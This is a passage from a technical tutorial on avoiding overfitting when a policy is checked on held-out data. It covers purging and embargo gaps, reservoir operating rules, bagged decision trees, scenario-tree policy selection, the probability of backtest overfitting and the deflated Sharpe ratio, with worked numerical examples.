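The gaps reduce both leaks. Finance researchers use *purging* to mean removing training data whose outcomes overlap the test block, and *embargo* to mean leaving a further gap to reduce correlation. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) used 21 days for each. A gap of that length reduces a daily correlation of 0.9 to 0.11, but reduces one of 0.99 only to 0.81, so the right gap depends on how slowly the correlation decays.

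That paper also used *combinatorial* cross-validation, splitting the record into ten blocks and testing on eight at a time. Each block is in the test set in 36 of the 45 possible choices, which gives 36 complete test histories. These hold far less information than 36 independent histories would, because they all come from the same ten blocks. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* reports a 2024 comparison in which the combinatorial method limited overfitting better than walk-forward testing, which remains the industry standard. When a test block is in the middle of the record, the policy can also learn from later years. This is harmless if the source is stationary, but if the source drifts, the test can understate how much the drift would hurt the policy in use.

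### What stock should a test block start with?

In the opening six-day example, with the reorder point at 5, suppose the last three days are the test block. The cost of each rule depends on the stock on the fourth morning.

| Stock on the fourth morning | Cost for $S=10$ | Cost for $S=9$ |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule's own earlier orders left (6 or 5 units) | 16 | 13 |
| None | 22 | 22 |

Starting every block with an empty shelf adds an opening delivery that a real shop would not need, and here it hides the difference between the rules. It is better to run each policy through the discarded days just before the block, without counting their cost, so that it starts the test with the stock left by its own decisions. The policy may also use earlier demands as inputs, because a real shop would know them. Stock left at the end of the block needs a value too, or a policy can look cheap merely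 by running down its stock.

A simulation of a large reservoir may need years of warm-up before the starting level stops affecting the results. *Fill-and-Spill* (2024), a study of the Folsom Reservoir in California, instead assigned an initial storage at the start of each training run. That choice can affect how well a policy appears to perform. In *Quadratic approximate dynamic programming for scheduling water resources* (2020), on Uruguay's hydropower, a learned policy's saving over a short-sighted one varied with the starting level and was 4% when the reservoirs started half full. When the starting level matters for that long, the owner should test the policy from several levels and report each result.

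### Leaving out one year at fourteen reservoirs

In *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies* (2024), Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues tuned release rules for 14 Californian reservoirs on about ten years of forecasts. Each rule had three adjustable numbers. Two set the tolerated forecast risk of overfilling at different lead times, and the third raised the flood-season storage limit. The search maximised average storage, with a large penalty for each day a release exceeded the safe maximum.

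The rules fitted to all the years stored more water than the simulated current rules, by 8.1% of capacity, and never released more than the safe maximum. Taylor and colleagues then refitted the rules with one year left out at a time. Average storage hardly changed at most sites, but releases in the left-out years exceeded the safe maximum on 20 days: 12 at Pine Flat and 7 at Pardee in 2017, and 1 at Exchequer in 2023. This happened when several floods arrived close together and the training years contained nothing similar. Fitting only three numbers still led to overfitting because a decade contains so few large floods.

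They then capped the storage limit by comparing the largest three-day inflow in the training years with the largest in 1994–2013. With the cap, no left-out year had an unsafe release, and storage fell by only 4%. The cap makes physical sense and draws on older data, but they added it after seeing the failures and tested it on the same years, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

### Choosing and averaging policies at Folsom

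In *Bootstrap Aggregation and Cross-Validation Methods to Reduce Overfitting in Reservoir Control Policy*, Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider (2020) used validation both to choose policies and to test them. Their policies for Folsom were binary decision trees. Each branch point checks a condition, such as whether the reservoir is above a certain level, and each final branch gives an action, such as releasing flood water or rationing supply. Earlier studies had found that searches for such policies tend to fit the particular sequence of floods and droughts in the training record.

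1. They trained on inflows from 1982–2016 and kept 1923–1981 for testing.
2. They trained 30 trees on the historical inflows and 30 on resampled inflows, which drew on a reconstruction of the river's flow in the distant past.
3. They selected trees either by their performance on the training inflows (calibration) or by their performance on separate inflows (validation).
4. They combined the trees into a single policy, in an extension of bagging (bootstrap aggregation).

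Selection with validation, together with some, but not all, ways of combining the trees, improved water supply and reduced flood risk on unseen inflows compared with the baseline, using the same amount of computing. The 59-year test is long by the standards of water planning, but its years come before the training years, so it doesn't show how the policies would handle a warmer climate. It also contains few major floods, so the flood result is less certain than the supply result.

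A short calculation shows why averaging can help. Suppose each tree's release differs from the best one by an error with variance 1, and any two trees' errors have correlation $r$. The average of $B$ releases has an error variance of

$$r+\frac{1-r}{B}.$$

With $r=0.5$ and 30 trees, this is 0.52. More trees cannot bring it below 0.5, because all the trees were trained on data from the same river. If the cost is convex in the release, the averaged decision never costs more than the average of the trees' costs. A fixed delivery charge makes the cost non-convex, so this guarantee no longer holds. If half the policies order ten units and half order nothing, the average order is five, and the shop pays the full delivery charge for half a load. A vote between the two actions is safer in that case.

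### Selecting by simulation

A planner with a simulator can draw as many fresh histories as needed for testing. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel (2011), in *Scenario Trees and Policy Selection for Multistage Stochastic Programming using Machine Learning*, use this to keep scenario trees usable despite their exponential growth with the number of stages.

1. Draw many small scenario trees, with the branching points placed at random.
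2. Find the best decisions on each tree.
3. Treat each past on the tree and the decision made there as an example, and fit several smooth rules to the examples. Adjust any decision that breaks a constraint.
4. Simulate every rule on the same large set of fresh scenarios and keep the best.
5. Simulate the winner on another fresh set to get an unbiased estimate of its value.

Most points on a small tree have only one continuation, so its decisions are made partly as if the future were known. The simulation in step 4 shows which rules are badly affected by this.

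In one test, a seller with a limited stock could sell at most one unit in each of 52 periods at a random price. A scenario tree with two branches per period would have about $4.5\times10^{15}$ scenarios. Defourny and colleagues drew 25 trees of about 52 scenarios each, fitted five rules to each tree, and simulated all 125 rules on 10,000 scenarios. For a risk-neutral seller with 20 units, the best rule earned 3.59, against 3.64 for the known optimum. For a strongly risk-averse seller, the best rule was worth 0.96, against 0.57 for the rule that would be optimal without risk aversion. Trees 25 times as large gave no clear improvement. Most of the small trees produced poor rules, but the method needs only one tree that produces a good rule. If 1% of trees are good, 300 random trees have a 95% chance of including at least one.

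The method needs known probability distributions, both to build the trees and to generate the fresh scenarios. If 125 rules are equally good and their estimation errors are independent, the best-scoring one looks about 2.6 standard errors better than it is. That is 0.026 standard deviations of a single scenario's result when each rule is tested on 10,000 scenarios, but 0.52 when each is tested on 25 recorded histories. An owner who has only a record can fit a model to it and simulate scenarios, but will then select the best rule for that model.

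### Every look uses up the test data

Held-out years become training data when the owner uses them to revise a policy, even if no algorithm trains on them. Suppose the owner tests a policy on four held-out years, dislikes the result, revises the policy and tests it again on the same years. If a policy's average daily cost has a standard deviation of 1 across years, then after ten equally good versions with independent errors, the one with the best result will appear to cost about 0.77 a day less than it really does.

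The usual defence is to make all choices on a validation period and use a separate test period once. The *reusable holdout*, proposed by Dwork and colleagues in 2015, limits how much the analyst learns each time they use the test set. The analyst sees the held-out result only when it differs clearly from the training result, and then with random noise added. This lets an analyst with a large test set use it for more questions, but does little for a shop that has only four years of data to set aside.

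Correcting for selection requires at least a count of the attempts. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of automated trading systems, gives an example with four prompts and three memory settings, with each combination run five times. Comparing the five-run averages means choosing among 12 options, while picking the best single run means choosing among up to 60. The log of attempts should also include failed candidates, revisions made after seeing returns, and decisions about when to stop. The ablation tables in the studies it reviewed did not contain enough of this history to compute either of the two corrections described next.

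### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues propose measuring how often the strategy that performs best on one half of the record performs badly on the other half. They put the profits of all $N$ strategies the researcher tried in a table, with one column per strategy and one row per date. Then they follow these steps.

1. Cut the rows into an even number of blocks, usually 16.
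2. Take every way of choosing half the blocks as the selection half. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.
3. Find the strategy that performs best on the selection half.
4. Rank that strategy among all $N$ on the other half, where 1 is the worst, and divide the rank by $N+1$ to get $\omega$.
5. Compute $\lambda=\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$, which is negative when the winner falls below the median.
6. The *probability of backtest overfitting* (PBO) is the share of splits with $\lambda\le0$.

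Here is a small case with four strategies and four yearly blocks.

| Strategy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A has the highest profit, 7, on years 1 and 2, but it comes last on years 3 and 4. The winner also comes last on the held-out years in four of the other five splits. The exception is C, which wins on years 2 and 4 and stays above the median on years 1 and 3, so the PBO is 5/6. Yet C does best on the whole record and never comes last on any pair of years. The PBO measures how reliable it is to pick the policy with the highest profit on half of this record, and is only weak evidence about C itself.

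Bailey and colleagues tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on 1,000 days of simulated prices that followed a random walk. The best version had a yearly *Sharpe ratio* (average return divided by its standard deviation) of 1.27, and the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was 55%. When they added a real monthly effect, the best version's Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%.

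They also ran tests with 100 strategies over 1,000 days. When one strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2 and the rest had 0, the PBO was between 0.1 and 0.2. When the good strategy's ratio was 1, the PBO was 0.7 to 0.8, and when every strategy's was 0, it was close to 1. The last figure is misleading because they had adjusted every simulated series to have a Sharpe ratio of exactly 0 over the full period, which forces any strategy that does well on one half to do badly on the other. For unadjusted strategies with no skill, the two halves are independent and the winner falls below the median about half the time, as in the random-walk example. So a PBO near 0.5 means that selection added nothing. They used the same adjustment in the benchmarks for the accuracy check, where the average error was 2.1 percentage points.

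The estimate is also less precise than it seems. Bailey and colleagues put its error below one percentage point by treating the thousands of splits as independent. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) argues that the test halves are highly correlated, and all 12,870 do come from the same 16 blocks.

Bailey and colleagues warn of other limits to the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO). It is too low if the table of strategies omits failed ones or is padded with hopeless ones. If all the strategies are equally good, the PBO is high, although any of them would do. The method doesn't detect wrong trading costs, and a researcher who searches for the strategy with the lowest PBO overfits the PBO.

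The method also assumes that the strategies in the table did not learn from the test half. A network that memorised the whole record would rank first on every half and get a PBO of zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) deals with this by retraining on each split. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a careful application of the method, requires the number of columns to match the number of logged trials.

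### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compare the winning strategy with the best result that luck alone would produce. If the Sharpe ratios of the $M$ strategies tried have a standard deviation of $s$, and $e_M$ is the expected maximum of $M$ standard normal draws, the benchmark is $SR_0=s\,e_M$. The deflated ratio is then

$$F\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR}-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\widehat{SR}+\frac{g_4-1}{4}\widehat{SR}^2}}\right),$$

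where $F$ is the standard normal distribution function, $\widehat{SR}$ the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, $T$ the number of periods, and $g_3$ and $g_4$ the skewness and kurtosis of its returns. Skewness measures asymmetry and kurtosis how heavy the tails are. A strategy with many small gains and a few large losses has negative skewness, which enlarges the denominator.

Suppose a strategy has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.27, or 0.08 a day, over 1,000 days of normally distributed returns, and the Sharpe ratios across the trials vary as much as chance alone would cause.

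| Independent trials | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 100 | 51% |
| 8,800 | 10% |

The deflated Sharpe ratio depends heavily on the effective number of independent trials, which the researcher has to estimate. Of 8,800 versions of one rule, many hold nearly the same positions, so the effective number is much smaller than 8,800. The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) interprets the result as the probability that the true Sharpe ratio is positive. That overstates it, because the result is one minus a p-value and does not account for how rare good strategies are.

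Neither correction can fix a faulty replay. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) notes that a strategy can pass every such test and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio when run in another backtesting program.

### When the record is too short to hold anything back

An owner with a handful of histories can do more by limiting the search than by testing its result. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, derive a *minimum backtest length* that grows with the number of strategies tried. Over $y$ years, the estimated yearly Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt y$. The best of $M$ independent worthless strategies is therefore expected to reach 1 if the record is shorter than $e_M^2$ years, where $e_M$ is the expected maximum of $M$ independent standard normal draws. That is about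 2.4 years for ten strategies, 6.3 for a hundred and 10.5 for a thousand. With three years of data, an owner should compare a few policies at most, chosen from theory or from experience with other products before looking at the record.

The owner can then fit on the whole record and use cross-validation in blocks to choose between two or three options, such as whether to use one order-up-to level or five. With so few options, the winner's cross-validated cost is only slightly too low.

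Another option is to test the selection procedure on artificial records. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) runs the complete search on synthetic data in which nothing is predictable, and rejects any procedure that still finds significant results in walk-forward tests. A shop owner could simulate a thousand records as short as the real one, run the entire selection on each, and measure how far the chosen rule falls short of the best rule, which is known because the data are simulated. This doesn't use up any real data, but the result depends on the models used for the simulations, so the owner should try several.

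If the chain has other shops, the owner can hold out shops instead of years, as long as the same weather or recession did not drive demand in all of them. The owner can also keep ordering by the old rule for a season and record what the new rule would have ordered. That season's demand comes after the owner chose the new rule, so it cannot have influenced that choice.
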